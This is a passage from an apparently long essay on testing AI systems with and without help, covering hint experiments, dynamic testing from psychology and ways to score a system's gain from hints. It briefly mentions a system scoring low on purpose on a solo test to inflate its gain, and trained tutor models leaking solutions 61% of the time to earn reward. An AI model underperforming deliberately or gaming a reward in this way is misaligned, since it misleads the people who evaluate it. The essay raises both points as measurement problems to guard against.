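However, Herrmann and colleagues call the social skills they found "specialized", and offer them as an alternative to the idea that people simply have more general intelligence. They note that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical problems but better on social ones, presumably because people have bred them to live in human company. Few would say this makes dogs more generally intelligent than chimpanzees, so social skill can evidently be separate from general intelligence.

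But the ability to learn from others has more uses than a pigeon's sense of direction, which does little besides help the bird get home. A child who can follow a demonstration can use that ability to learn cooking, carpentry or long division. The skill may have evolved for a special purpose, but it helps people learn almost every other skill they have, so it is reasonable to count it as part of general intelligence in humans.

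It is less clear that learning from others must also be part of general intelligence in a machine, because a machine might not need it. In Rogers's example, copying spreads because individual learners lose 4 points by exploring. If they lost only 1, they would get 9 points, and the first copier, with 8, would be at a disadvantage. Some AI systems may already be in this position in small puzzle games, where GPT-6 Astra needs fewer moves than most people and a mistake does no damage. If a system could explore everything that easily and safely, it would be odd to deny that it was generally intelligent just because it was bad at learning from others.

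No existing system is in that position outside games. Testing a drug's safety by trial and error can kill people, and an AI that ignored what doctors already knew would be a bad doctor even if it eventually learned the same things by itself. So the case for crediting help is strongest for tests meant to predict how a system will perform in the world, where trial and error can do harm.

Comparing the scores of children and chimpanzees also can't show how much the ability to learn from others adds when other abilities are equal, because the two species differ in so many ways. To find that out, researchers need to give similar learners the same task with and without instruction.

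## What help changes: experiments on people and machines

### Telling a model the rules

Several recent experiments compare how AI models do on the same task with and without help. The one most relevant to ARC-AGI-3 comes from *DiG-bench*, whose 70 games also hide their rules and goals. The games consist of short strings of text, so a model doesn't have to interpret pictures. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses, and in another, knaves tell the truth when knights outnumber them.

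The researchers ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on every game in the normal way, then again with a short description of how the game worked and what counted as winning, but no advice on strategy. The description raised its wins from 18 to 69. In the one game it still lost, it completed seven of the eight levels, compared with two without the description.

Gemini could evidently plan well enough for almost all the games, and its main difficulty was working out the rules. This supports the ARC Prize Foundation's decision to withhold instructions, because instructions would probably remove much of what its test is meant to measure. The researchers gave the rules to only one model and ran it only once on most games, but a difference of 51 games is far too large to be luck. Rules don't always help this much. In *Witness*, the suite of puzzle games with rule cards, one of the two models still had great difficulty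 after reading the cards.

*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how people learn the ARC-AGI-3 games, but it did not include help. The researchers recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played, and compared 144 successful playthroughs with published records from AI models. People often made do with a rough idea of how something worked. For example, one player noticed that an enemy followed the player's path but didn't work out how far behind it moved. Rough descriptions occurred in half of the human playthroughs, but in only 14% of successful playthroughs by models in three special harnesses. A vague hint might therefore be nearly as useful to a person as an exact rule, but testing this would require an experiment that offers hints.

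A good lesson, unlike a description of one game's rules, should also help with problems the teacher didn't cover. In *TeachBench* (2026), a teacher model tutored a student model on the knowledge behind a set of exam questions, without using the questions themselves. The best teacher raised the student's accuracy by 7.63 points. Tutoring also helped more than giving the student the same knowledge to read, so the conversation itself seems to have been useful. However, the experiment compares teachers, and comparing students would require giving several of them the same teacher.

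### A manual, a video and a message

A little instruction can give people a large head start. In *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues recruited people online to play Frostbite, an Atari game with ice floes, birds and an igloo. One group learned only which keys to use. Another first read the game's original manual, and a third watched an 86-second video of someone else playing. A fourth group got no help and played a version with blurred objects, in which a bird looked like a blob. The table gives each group's average score in its first game.

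| Condition | Players | Average first score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71 | 356 | 167–545 |
| No help, blurred objects | 63 | 417 | 216–618 |
| Watched the video | 72 | 1,144 | 683–1,605 |
| Read the manual | 72 | 1,848 | 1,144–2,552 |

Players without help took about five minutes to reach 1,000 points. The video showed a game that was better than 79% of those in an earlier round. The manual also helped, although its readers, unlike the video's viewers, had no play to copy. Tsividis and colleagues take this as a hint that people used the information to build a mental model of the game. Recognizing the birds made no detectable difference, presumably because birds in Frostbite push the player around and so don't behave like most real birds.

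The confidence intervals for the manual and the video overlap, so the manual may not have been more effective. Hillier and colleagues do cite a 2023 experiment by Sumers and colleagues in which demonstrations without explanations conveyed concepts less well than a conversation with a teacher.

In *Language and Experience* (2025), Colas, Mills and colleagues put people and a computer model through the same experiment. They used ten simple video games in which colored squares moved around a grid, and players had to discover what each color did and how to win. Each of the 120 human participants played five games with a limited number of lives. A third learned alone, a third also read a message from an earlier human player, and a third also read a message from the model. The model played under the same three conditions, 20 times in each.

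The model learns by keeping 20 theories of the game and revising them as it plays. Each theory is a small program that states what every object does, what happens when two objects collide, and how the game ends. To check a theory against experience, the model replays its own actions in the program and counts how often the simulation produces what really happened. To check it against advice, the model uses a language model, Llama 3.1, to estimate how likely somebody who believed the theory would be to write that message. It then combines the two by Bayes' rule. For two rival theories, *A* and *B*, the rule gives:

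$$
\frac{P(A \mid E, L)}{P(B \mid E, L)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)} \times \frac{P(L \mid A)}{P(L \mid B)}
$$

Here *E* is the player's experience and *L* is the advice. The left side is the odds of theory *A* against theory *B* given both. The first fraction on the right is the odds at the start, which favor the simpler theory. The other two compare how well the theories explain the experience and the advice.

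Suppose a player initially puts the odds that yellow objects are deadly at 1 to 3. The player then reads the message "avoid yellow", which someone who believed yellow was deadly would be 12 times as likely to write as someone who didn't. The odds rise to 12 to 3, a probability of 80%. If the player later touches a yellow object and survives, which is 20 times as likely if yellow is harmless, the odds fall to 12 to 60, or about 17%. So the player can recover from bad advice, but only by touching a yellow object, which the advice discourages.

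Advice also affects which theories the model considers, since the language model suggests rules that would fit the message. The model chooses its next action by weighing how much the action would help it win against how useful it would be as an experiment, which depends on how much its 20 theories differ in the results they predict.

Messages from human players reduced the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the model. People learned at least as well from the model's messages as from other people's. The model had more trouble with human messages than with its own, because people included remarks such as "orange is like terminator". Advice helped most when a game had obscure rules or several dangers, and least when it mainly required quick reactions. Used as a player by itself, Llama 3.1 did poorly without advice and hardly improved with it, solving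 even the first level in only three of the ten games.

### Does help change who comes first?

In the experiment by Colas and colleagues, the computer model learned faster than people both with and without human advice. Advice saved people more attempts than it saved the model, but the model needed fewer attempts without advice, so it had less room to improve.

Among language models, the order often does change. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models five attempts at each task under two conditions. The model either started afresh each time or learned what was wrong with each failed attempt before trying again. It passed the task if any attempt succeeded. Both conditions allowed five attempts, so extra tries can't explain the difference between them. The table shows the gap between the best and worst models.

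| Benchmark | Gap without feedback | Gap with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF (following complex instructions) | 33.3 points | 6.7 points |
| MBPP Pro (programming) | 18.5 points | 31.1 points |
| HumanEval Pro (programming) | 10.8 points | 51.7 points |

On AdvancedIF, Anthropic's Sonnet came last without feedback and tied for first with it. The comparison used only 30 tasks, so the final gap of 6.7 points amounts to two tasks, and the order near the top means little. On HumanEval Pro, a programming benchmark, models that scored similarly without feedback differed greatly in how well they used it. Choosing a model by its results without feedback on ten of these tasks would, on average, yield one that solved 70.8% of new tasks with feedback. Choosing by results with feedback would raise this to 96.8%.

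Across 26 model-benchmark pairs, scores with and without feedback had a rank correlation of 0.68, where 1 would mean an identical order. Some of that agreement is automatic, because the first attempt comes before any feedback and a model that succeeds on it passes in both conditions. The correlation between working well alone and using feedback well is therefore probably below 0.68.

Two studies that gave models feedback from software found similar reversals. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for ABAP Code Generation* (2026) tested models on writing code in ABAP, a programming language for business software. Claude Sonnet 4 led on the first attempt with 24.1%, ahead of GPT-5 with 19.3%, but after five rounds of error messages from the compiler, GPT-5 led with 77.1%. In *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026), models designed mechanical parts,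 and a program calculated how the parts would behave under load. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best first attempts, at 32.7%, but did slightly worse after feedback, while GPT-5.4 rose from 23.3% to 42.1%.

A compiler contains no solution to pass on, so these two results are about tools rather than help from another agent. The tests in the experiment by Yen and colleagues are closer to help, because the people who wrote them knew what a correct program should do, and a report of a failed test can include the expected output.

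Other evidence suggests that help can leave rankings unchanged. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gave hints of increasing strength to several families of similarly trained models of different sizes. Accuracy rose smoothly with the strength of the hint, and a stronger hint had much the same effect as a larger model. If so, a small model with a strong hint can match a large one with a weak hint, but the large one should normally score higher when both get the same hint. The reversals in other experiments may be due to differences in how companies train their models.

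*DiG-bench* can't settle whether help changes how models rank on games with hidden rules, because only Gemini received the rules. Without them, Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games and Gemini won 18. If both models had read the rules, both might have won nearly all 70, which would have closed the gap without putting Gemini ahead. There is even less evidence about individual people. Tsividis and colleagues put different people in each group, so their results can't show whether someone who learns quickly alone also benefits more from a manual.

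### Does help replace exploration?

Many of the games in *DiG-bench* include a "creative mode", a sandbox where the player can experiment without using up limited moves. In one game, a player finds that its bridge is too short to cross a triple barrier, enters the sandbox, and discovers that standing on a certain symbol makes the bridge three times as long. Gemini almost stopped using creative mode once it had a description of the rules. This was sensible because the description was accurate and complete, which left little to learn by experimenting. Stopping is riskier when a teacher has explained only part of a task.

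In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011), Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues tested this with 85 preschoolers at a science museum. They built a toy out of plastic pipes with four hidden functions: it could squeak, light up, play notes and show a mirror. In the first condition, an adult said "I'm going to show you how my toy works" and made it squeak. In the second, she did the same but then broke off, saying she had to go and write something down. In the third, she seemed to discover the squeak by accident, and in the fourth, she only showed the child the toy. She then left each child to play and see how the toy worked.

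| What the adult did | Seconds of play | Different actions | Other functions found (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the squeak | 119 | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| Taught the squeak, then broke off | 180 | 5.3 | 1.30 |
| Found the squeak by accident | 133 | 5.9 | 1.20 |
| Showed only the toy | 206 | 6.2 | 1.15 |

Children who had an uninterrupted lesson explored less and found fewer of the other functions. They spent 68% of their time on the squeaker, compared with 53% after the interrupted lesson and 38% after the accident.

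Bonawitz and colleagues argue that the children were reasoning correctly. A helpful teacher who knows that a toy has four functions will show all four, so if she shows only one, the child can conclude that there probably aren't any more. That conclusion doesn't follow if the teacher had to leave early or didn't know the toy herself, and in those cases the children kept exploring. In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing an adult teach another child, but not after overhearing a lesson to an adult, who might have needed to learn something different.

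The same reasoning applies to hints in a test. A test-taker that assumes the hints are complete may miss whatever they leave out, so the designer should say whether they are complete.

Advice can also make exploration safer and better aimed. In four of the games used by Colas and colleagues, players who had read a warning about a danger died 37% to 67% less often. In a game where players had to create tools by combining objects, those who knew this was possible found the essential combinations 43% to 83% faster.

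But in another game, one human player and one run of the model received a false warning that green blocks were dangerous. Neither touched green in the first three attempts, while other players touched it about five times on average. One person and one run are too few to show how often this happens, but the result is what we would expect from the yellow example.

Partial advice can do similar harm when learners pass it on. Colas and colleagues ran chains of ten model players, each of which had two lives and then wrote a message for the next. Later players generally did better than earlier ones. But one game had two good strategies, and a message could describe only one. In that game, later players sometimes did worse, apparently because the message had steered them away from the other strategy.

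None of these experiments shows how a current language model behaves after a wrong or incomplete hint. *DiG-bench* could test this by leaving one rule out of its descriptions and checking whether Gemini goes back to the sandbox.

### Can a strong solo learner be a poor pupil?

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave models nearly ideal tutoring to see how much of it they could use. When a model answered a question incorrectly, a second model that had the correct answer, and sometimes a worked solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The first model could try up to ten times. The researchers tested three Llama models and two versions of Claude 3.7 on nine sets of questions, from trivia to competition mathematics.

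The models improved quickly for two to four rounds and then leveled off below the accuracy they should have reached by using all the good feedback. The version of Claude with extended thinking was the best solo solver on the competition problems, starting at about 50% while the others started between 20% and 35%, but it too stayed well below its target. On those problems, the best models ended 15 to 25 points short. (The set has only 30 problems, so this is roughly five to seven of them.)

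For both versions of Claude on four of the sets, an AI grader attributed 63% to 100% of the remaining errors to the model's failure to use clear, accurate feedback. Human checkers agreed with 96% of the grader's judgments. On multiple-choice questions, models often stayed with an option after learning that it was wrong. The researchers couldn't explain this resistance by overconfidence, the number of reasoning steps, or the familiarity of the topic. Models did better when they were made to discard answers they had already tried, but they still fell short of the target.

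These models are old, and the best recent ones can follow simple corrections almost perfectly. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 19 models wrote short texts under strict conditions, such as an exact number of words. After each draft, a program reported everything that was still wrong, including how many words to add or delete. With up to eight revisions, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 99.8% of the time, Claude Opus 5 99.0%, and the weakest model 17.4%.

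Model size did not predict the other results well. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, succeeded 75.8% of the time, while Qwen3 32B, about four times as large, succeeded 56.0% of the time. To check whether Llama had simply written better first drafts, the researchers gave pairs of models the same drafts to revise for length. Starting from drafts by another small model, GLM-4 9B, Llama succeeded in 85.4% of cases and GLM in 8.3%. A model can therefore be much better at using help than its size would suggest, at least when the help is as simple as "delete six words".

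The clearest evidence that the ability to solve problems alone can differ from the ability to use help comes from Google DeepMind. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost equally accurate on their first attempts at a set of hard mathematics problems, but GPT-5 did better once a teacher started commenting on their mistakes. The teacher had the solution but almost never revealed it.

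The researchers then tried to train a small model, Gemma 3 12B, to use feedback. They trained one copy to answer mathematics problems in a single attempt, and another through conversations with a teacher. Both copies improved about equally on first attempts, so they would have scored roughly the same on a solo test, but the second pulled further ahead with each round of feedback.

The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash received the same kind of training, again only on mathematics. When a teacher gave feedback on language puzzles, conversational training raised the model's accuracy from 42% to 56%, while training on single attempts left it at 42%. Before the conversational training, the model sometimes answered a precise correction by repeating its mistake word for word.

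A strong learner can also seem to learn poorly because its teacher is too weak. In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026), GPT-5 scored 82.8% on a difficult mathematics test when it was told only whether each answer was right. When it received comments from GPT-5 mini instead, it scored 74.5%. GPT-5 mini could solve only 62.5% of the problems on its first attempt, so its comments were often unreliable. GPT-5 would have done better if it had ignored some of them.

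A strong learner may also have less left to learn. The mistakes it still makes alone are probably the hardest to correct, so a small improvement after feedback, or even a slight decline like that of Opus 4.7 on the mechanical parts, is weak evidence that it can't be taught. To tell whether a model is hard to teach or has little left to learn, researchers could compare models on problems that all of them had failed alone, giving each the same feedback on the same wrong answer. The drafts that Llama and GLM shared come close to this, but only for very simple tasks.

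Learning from a teacher can also improve solo work. After its training in conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better without a teacher on eight of ten tasks, including mazes and word games, and its average score rose from 46.9 to 51.7. But what the model learns from a teacher in an ordinary conversation doesn't last, a problem Klissarov and colleagues leave to future work.

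## Scoring what a learner gains from help

Psychologists also assess individual children by comparing their results with and without help, which they call dynamic testing. In an ordinary intelligence test, the examiner follows a script, and a hint would count as a measurement error, according to *Dynamic assessment* (Elliott, Resing and Beckmann, 2018). In a dynamic test, the examiner teaches the child during the test and records how much the child benefits.

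The usual reason for scoring what a learner gains from help is that IQ tests measure skills people already have, which depend partly on schooling and upbringing. Christian Hahm makes this point in a summary, for an AGI research group at Temple University, of Grigorenko and Sternberg's 1998 review *Dynamic Testing*. People who favor testing a system alone also object to measuring acquired skill, but they try to remove the effect of earlier lessons, while dynamic testers give everyone a new lesson.

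### Equal alone, unequal with guidance

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued for such tests in the early 1930s. In *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age* (translated in 2017), he imagines two children with a mental age of seven, meaning each can solve the problems a typical seven-year-old can. An examiner then offers leading questions, examples and demonstrations. With this help, one child can solve problems meant for nine-year-olds, while the other can only solve problems up to the level of seven and a half. The zone of proximal development is Vygotsky's term for the distance between what a child can do alone and with guidance. It is two years for the first child and six months for the second.

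Vygotsky credited the extra two years to the child rather than the examiner. He argued that imitation takes understanding, so children can only copy solutions that are already nearly within their reach. If they could copy any solution, both children would have got to nine. He also predicted that a child will be able to do alone tomorrow what it can do with help today.

His reply works for hints and demonstrations but not for finished answers. System C forwards every puzzle to an expert and can enter the expert's answers without understanding them, so its "zone" would extend as far as the expert's knowledge.

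*Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning* has a milder version of this problem. The researchers gave eight Llama models worked examples, chosen to make the known correct answer most likely. With these examples, a model with 8 billion parameters was competitive with 70-billion-parameter models on school mathematics. The other task was to judge whether a text was for, against or neutral towards something. With only three possible answers, well-chosen examples could make the right one more likely without teaching the model anything. Examples also sometimes made a model fail a question it had answered correctly alone. The researchers left these losses out of the zone, which is reasonable for measuring potential, but a score for gain should subtract them.

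### Two ways to run a dynamic test

In the first procedure, the examiner tests the child, teaches the child, and then gives a second test with new problems of the same kind. The lesson is usually the same for every child. The score can be the result of the second test or the improvement from the first test to the second.

People often improve on a second test just from having taken the first, so a careful study also needs a group that practices without a lesson. *Dynamic Testing in a Heterogeneous Clinical Sample* used this design with patients, training some and giving others only practice. A later test can show whether the improvement lasts. *Predictive validity of dynamic testing and working memory* (2011) tested 78 children on working-memory tasks under "initial", "gain" and "maintenance" conditions, which correspond roughly to solo, assisted and retained scores.

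The second procedure, graduated prompts, combines the lesson with the test. When the child gets stuck, the examiner gives the first of a fixed series of hints, which might be as vague as "look at the colors again". If that doesn't work, the next hint is more explicit, and the last one is the answer or a full demonstration. The score is the number of hints the child needs. Some examiners then give a new problem and count the hints again, since a child who learned from the first problem should need fewer.

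### Do the scores predict later learning?

The evidence for Vygotsky's prediction is mixed. Caffrey, Fuchs and Fuchs (2008) reviewed 24 studies and found that dynamic and ordinary tests correlated about equally well with later achievement. But when researchers put both scores into the same statistical model, the dynamic score explained some differences between children that the ordinary score did not.

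*Dynamic Assessment of Reading Difficulties* describes a more favorable result by Byrne and colleagues, who followed children from kindergarten to fifth grade. How fast a child's reading improved over several weeks predicted later performance better than the level the child reached by the end of those weeks. The dynamic score accounted for 9% to 21% of the variation, depending on the measure.

*Differential Effects of Social and Digital Feedback Interventions* reports a less favorable result. Children used shapes to solve puzzles of the form "A is to B as C is to what?" Some got feedback and prompts from a computer, while a control group solved the same puzzles without them. The researchers expected the version with feedback to predict school grades better, but the two versions' correlations with grades were almost identical. When they left out the high-achieving children, only the version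 with feedback was still meaningfully related to grades. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but the strongest children may have had little left to gain from the feedback, which would explain the result.

Elliott and colleagues explain why even a perfect dynamic test might predict poorly. They imagine a struggling pupil, Olivia, whose dynamic test shows a lot of untapped potential. If she returns to the same classroom without extra help, she will keep struggling, and the prediction will be wrong. Similarly, an AI system's assisted score is a good guide for a company whose staff will answer the system's questions, but a poor one for a company that plans to run it unattended overnight.

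This evidence suggests that a score for learning from help is worth adding to a solo score but could not replace it. However, most of the evidence is about children's schoolwork, and pupils differ much less from one another than AI systems do.

### Four scores for three systems

The ranking of the three imaginary systems from the opening depends on the choice of score. A scored 60 alone and 65 with hints, B scored 30 alone and 85 with hints, and C scored 0 alone and 100 with an expert.

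The simplest score is the raw gain, the assisted score minus the solo score. It comes to 5 for A, 55 for B and 100 for C. A had no chance of beating B, because a system that starts at 60 can gain at most 40 points. One way to correct for this is to calculate the gain as a share of the room left:

$$
g = \frac{\text{assisted score} - \text{solo score}}{100 - \text{solo score}}
$$

A then gets 5/40, or 12.5%, and B gets 55/70, or about 79%. C still comes first with 100%.

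A hint count measures the average number of steps of help a learner needs per puzzle. Suppose that the score out of 100 is the percentage of puzzles solved, and that the tester gives up to four hints per puzzle, one at a time, and then the answer, which counts as a fifth step. Suppose also that if hints help at all, the first is enough. In 100 puzzles, A solves 60 alone and 5 with one hint, and needs all five steps for the other 35, so its average is 1.8. B solves 30 alone and 55 with one hint, and needs the answer to 15, so its average is 1.3. C solves none alone and can't use hints, so it needs the answer every time and its average is 5, the worst possible.

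The order of A and B depends on how early the hints start to work. If success on a puzzle took three hints instead of one, A would average 1.9 and B 2.4. Someone has to decide how much worse it is to need a third hint than a first.

The retained score is the score on new puzzles of the same kind after the help is removed. Suppose A scores 62, B scores 70 and C scores 0.

| System | Alone | With help | Raw gain | Share of room left | Hints per puzzle | Retained score |
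|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 65 | 5 | 12.5% | 1.8 | 62 |
| B | 30 | 85 | 55 | 79% | 1.3 | 70 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 5.0 | 0 |

C ranks first on both measures of gain but last on retained score. A low solo score also increases raw gain, even if the learner scores low on purpose. If A deliberately scored 10 on the solo test, its gain would rise to 55, the same as B's, and its share of the room left would rise from 12.5% to 61%, but its retained score would still be 62.

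But a retained score alone doesn't show how much a system learned from the help. A would have scored about 60 even if it had ignored every hint. Subtracting the solo score leaves 2 points for A, 40 for B and 0 for C, but this again rewards systems for starting low. A safer method is to give a second copy of each system the same amount of practice without help, then compare the two copies on the new puzzles. If A's second copy also reaches 62, A learned nothing from the hints. This comparison is easier with machines than with children, because a tester can copy or reset a model but can't make a child forget a lesson.

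The distinction between performing well with help and learning from it also matters for people who learn with AI. *Agentivism* (Yan and Gašević, 2026) describes students who wrote better essays with an AI's help but gained no more knowledge than others. It proposes counting something as learned only if the student can later explain or apply it with less support.

### AhaBench

*AhaBench* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt so far to score AI models in this way. In one of its three parts, the model reads the beginning of a strange story and asks up to 20 questions to discover what happened. A host that knows the solution answers briefly, mostly with yes or no. The score is out of 100, with 70 points for a correct and complete explanation and 30 for asking few questions.

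The model works through seven stories. The first comes with a full sample conversation in which someone uncovers the solution. The next five come with only the first ten, eight, six, four and two turns of such a conversation, in that order, and the seventh comes without a hint. The model gets the official solution after each story, and still has the first six solutions when it reaches the last story. Cheng and colleagues compare its score on the seventh story with the score of a fresh copy of the model on the same story. They do this three times with each story in last place, in each of four languages, which gives up to 84 comparisons per model.

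The table gives the average results. The shares of room left are approximate. Each is the gain with hints divided by the difference between 100 and the solo score.

| Model | Alone | Gain with hints | Share of room left | Gain after the hints stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 41.6 | 38.9 | 67% | 2.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 32.2 | 42.5 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 24.5 | 50.1 | 66% | 12.6 |
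| Kimi K2 Thinking | 22.4 | 48.3 | 62% | −3.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Thinking | 9.4 | 56.5 | 62% | 5.9 |

Raw gain with hints ranks the models almost in reverse order of their solo scores, with the weakest, DeepSeek, in first place. The five are nearly level once we allow for how much room each had to improve, so most of the apparent difference in learning from hints came from their different starting scores. The share of the gain each model kept, in the last column, separates them better. Qwen was the best learner by this measure, keeping about a quarter of its gain. Gemini kept 7% but still had the highest final score, 44.4 against Qwen's 37.1.

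Cheng and colleagues conclude that experience helps some models but doesn't replace guidance. But the drop in performance after the hints stop probably overstates how dependent the models are. A hint about one story contains facts that are useless for the next, so even a perfect learner would do somewhat worse without new ones. A strategy can carry over, such as checking early whether an important object is what it seems.

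Another part of the benchmark tests how well a model uses a lesson. After trying a programming problem, the model receives either the answer alone or a full lesson, which adds an explanation and working code. It then has to solve the same kind of problem with new inputs. Qwen solved 94% of the new problems after the full lesson and 6% after the answer alone. GPT-5.4 solved 78% after the full lesson and 34% after the answer alone, so it was worse than Qwen at using a full lesson but much better at working out a method from an answer.

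Models can get a high score here without remembering anything, because the lesson, including the code, stays in view during the second problem. Adapting somebody else's program is a useful skill, but testing it this way is more like an open-notes exam than one taken from memory.

### What can go wrong, and some remedies

Ceiling effects get worse as models improve. With its best harness, GPT-6 Astra did so well on ARC-AGI-3 that help could hardly have raised its score. Dividing the gain by the largest gain possible doesn't solve this, because a system that goes from 98% to 99% then gets credit for half the possible gain. Designers need tasks that every system sometimes fails without help.

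Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, make such a check when they measure how much an AI tutor teaches a small Llama model. They let the model try each problem 16 times before the lesson and discard problems that it almost always or almost never solves. When the model improves, they divide its gain by the room it had left to improve. When it gets worse, they use the plain difference, because dividing would turn a fall from 95% to 90% into a loss of 100%.

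Differences between scores are also less reliable than the scores themselves, because luck affects both scores. Suppose A's scores of 60 and 65 each come from 100 separate puzzles. Its gain of 5 then has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the true change could easily be a loss. A tester would need roughly 720 puzzles in each condition to be reasonably sure that a gain of 5 was above zero. B's gain of 55 has a margin of about 11 points, so it is clearly above zero.

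Ranking many systems by gain is harder still. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between test-takers and not luck. If solo and assisted scores vary by similar amounts, the reliability of the gain is

$$
r_{\text{gain}} = \frac{r - c}{1 - c}
$$

where *r* is the average reliability of the two scores and *c* is the correlation between them. With two fairly good tests, each with a reliability of 0.8, and a correlation of 0.7, the result is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. Two thirds of the variation in gain would be noise. The closer the two rankings are, the worse this gets, since there is less real difference left to measure.

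Testers can address this by using many tasks, running each several times, and giving the same tasks to a fresh copy of the system without help, so that an unusually easy task raises both scores. They should also publish the margin of error. In *AhaBench*, the interval for Qwen's gain of 12.6 points runs from 7.4 to 20.0. The intervals for the other four models all include zero, so their order in the last column could be due to chance.

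A third difficulty is that helpers differ in quality, as the teacher models in *TeachBench* did. Educational psychologists also find feedback and teaching hard to standardize, and *When, How, and If Intelligence Testing Matters for Academic Achievement* gives this as one reason why dynamic assessment is hard to study. An AI helper with fixed rules is easier to standardize than a person. The host in *AhaBench* is GPT-5.4, and people who checked 100 randomly chosen conversations found that every reply followed the rules.

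One consistent helper may suit some learners more than others. Bieger, Thórisson and Steunebrink point out in *The Pedagogical Pentagon* that explaining something by analogy is useless if the learner can't reason by analogy. A fair test should therefore have every system work with the same several helpers, each with a different style, and report the best result as well as the average.

Hints can also lower a learner's chance of success. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), researchers gave a model progressively more pieces of a worked chain of reasoning. On 68% to 75% of the problems, the model's chance of success did not rise steadily with more pieces, and some later pieces seemed to distract it. This undermines the hint count, which relies on the assumption that a learner who succeeds with two hints would also succeed with three. Designers could try their hints on other models first and drop any that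 lower the success rate.

Testers could also include a few incorrect hints. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) compares models' accuracy with no hint, a correct hint and an incorrect hint. If a system gains 30 points from correct hints and loses 30 from incorrect ones, it is probably just following the hints. A critical learner should lose much less than it gains.

The last problem is that hints can give away the answer. Macina and colleagues guard against this in two ways. After a lesson on one problem, the student model has to solve a variant with different numbers or a different story. During this second test, the researchers replace everything the tutor wrote with "(hidden)", so the student sees only what it wrote itself. Either safeguard would be weak alone, because the student could copy the answer into its own notes if the problem stayed the same, or follow the tutor's worked solution line by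 line if the tutor's words stayed in view.

These safeguards stop a tutor from earning a reward just by showing the student the answer, but it can still give the answer away. Macina and colleagues trained tutors by rewarding them for the student's improvement on the second test. Without a further rule, a tutor gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, and its students improved just as much as those of a tutor that withheld it. The researchers therefore had another AI judge each conversation and penalized tutors for giving away the solution or saying anything false.

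The 61% is less alarming for someone testing the learner. A learner that hears the solution to one problem and can then solve a different one has still learned something. But it had less to work out than a learner that got only a hint, so leaks make two systems' scores hard to compare. A judge should mark leaks, and testers should compare scores only between lessons with similar amounts of help.

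It isn't clear what it means to withdraw help from a language model, because its weights usually don't change during a conversation. *AhaBench* keeps the lesson in view, Macina and colleagues keep only the student's own words, and Hendrycks and colleagues start a new session for their memory tests. B might score 85, 70 and 30 under these three rules, so testers need to state which rule they used when they report a retained score.

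### Teaching machines in order to test them

The idea of testing a machine by teaching it is older than today's language models. *AGI Preschool* (Bugaj and Goertzel, 2009) proposed virtual worlds modeled on preschools, where early AGI systems would learn from teachers and perform evaluation tasks. Systems that graduated would move on to more advanced schooling. This lets the test start well below adult level, but it assumes that an AGI would develop roughly as a child does. Language models have developed differently, since they could write essays before they could reliably solve a children's puzzle.

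The company GoodAI built a similar test in software, called *School for AI*, which doesn't separate training from testing. By default, an agent passes a lesson when it chooses the right action 20 times in a row within a limited number of training examples. This standard is strict, since an agent that is right 90% of the time has only a 12% chance of getting any particular 20 in a row right. The limit on examples also makes the result somewhat like a hint count, because a slow learner may run out of examples before passing.

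*Raising AI* (Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett, 2014) gives a theoretical reason for including a teacher. It distinguishes a system's realized intelligence, what it shows now, from its potential intelligence, the most it could ever show. A well-taught system realizes more of its potential, so it can reach a given level with less potential than a system left to itself. A low solo score may therefore be due to a poor upbringing. A high retained score after good teaching is better evidence of potential, but it sets only a minimum, because a better teacher might have helped the same system score higher.

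They list nine methods of tutoring, including breaking a task into parts, starting with easier versions, demonstrating, coaching and taking control of the learner's actions. They illustrate most of these with a simple program that learned by trial and error to cross a grid and solve a small sliding puzzle. In their examples, tutoring reduced the number of steps the program needed to reach perfect play, but they warn that a tutor can teach the wrong thing and that leaving a learner alone sometimes works better.

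A range of methods like this would make a fairer test than a single kind of hint, since a system that can't follow an explanation may still learn from a demonstration. In 2014, the tutors were hard to find. Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett noted that a human tutor's time may be worth more than the learner's, and that no person can keep up with a program that takes thousands of steps a second. They suggested that specialized AI systems might teach instead. Macina and colleagues have since trained tutors with 4 to 27 billion parameters and released them publicly, so different laboratories could now use the same tutor to teach their models.

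## Tests that include other agents, and tests of asking for help

In a test, a system might learn from a tutor, compete with rivals, work with teammates, or need a fact that only another agent knows. One formal definition of intelligence covers all these cases because it counts success in every situation that a computer could simulate.

### Success in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is whatever the agent observes and acts on. It also sends the agent rewards, which are numbers that show how well it is doing and add up to at most 1. The intelligence of an agent *π* is

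$$
\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi
$$

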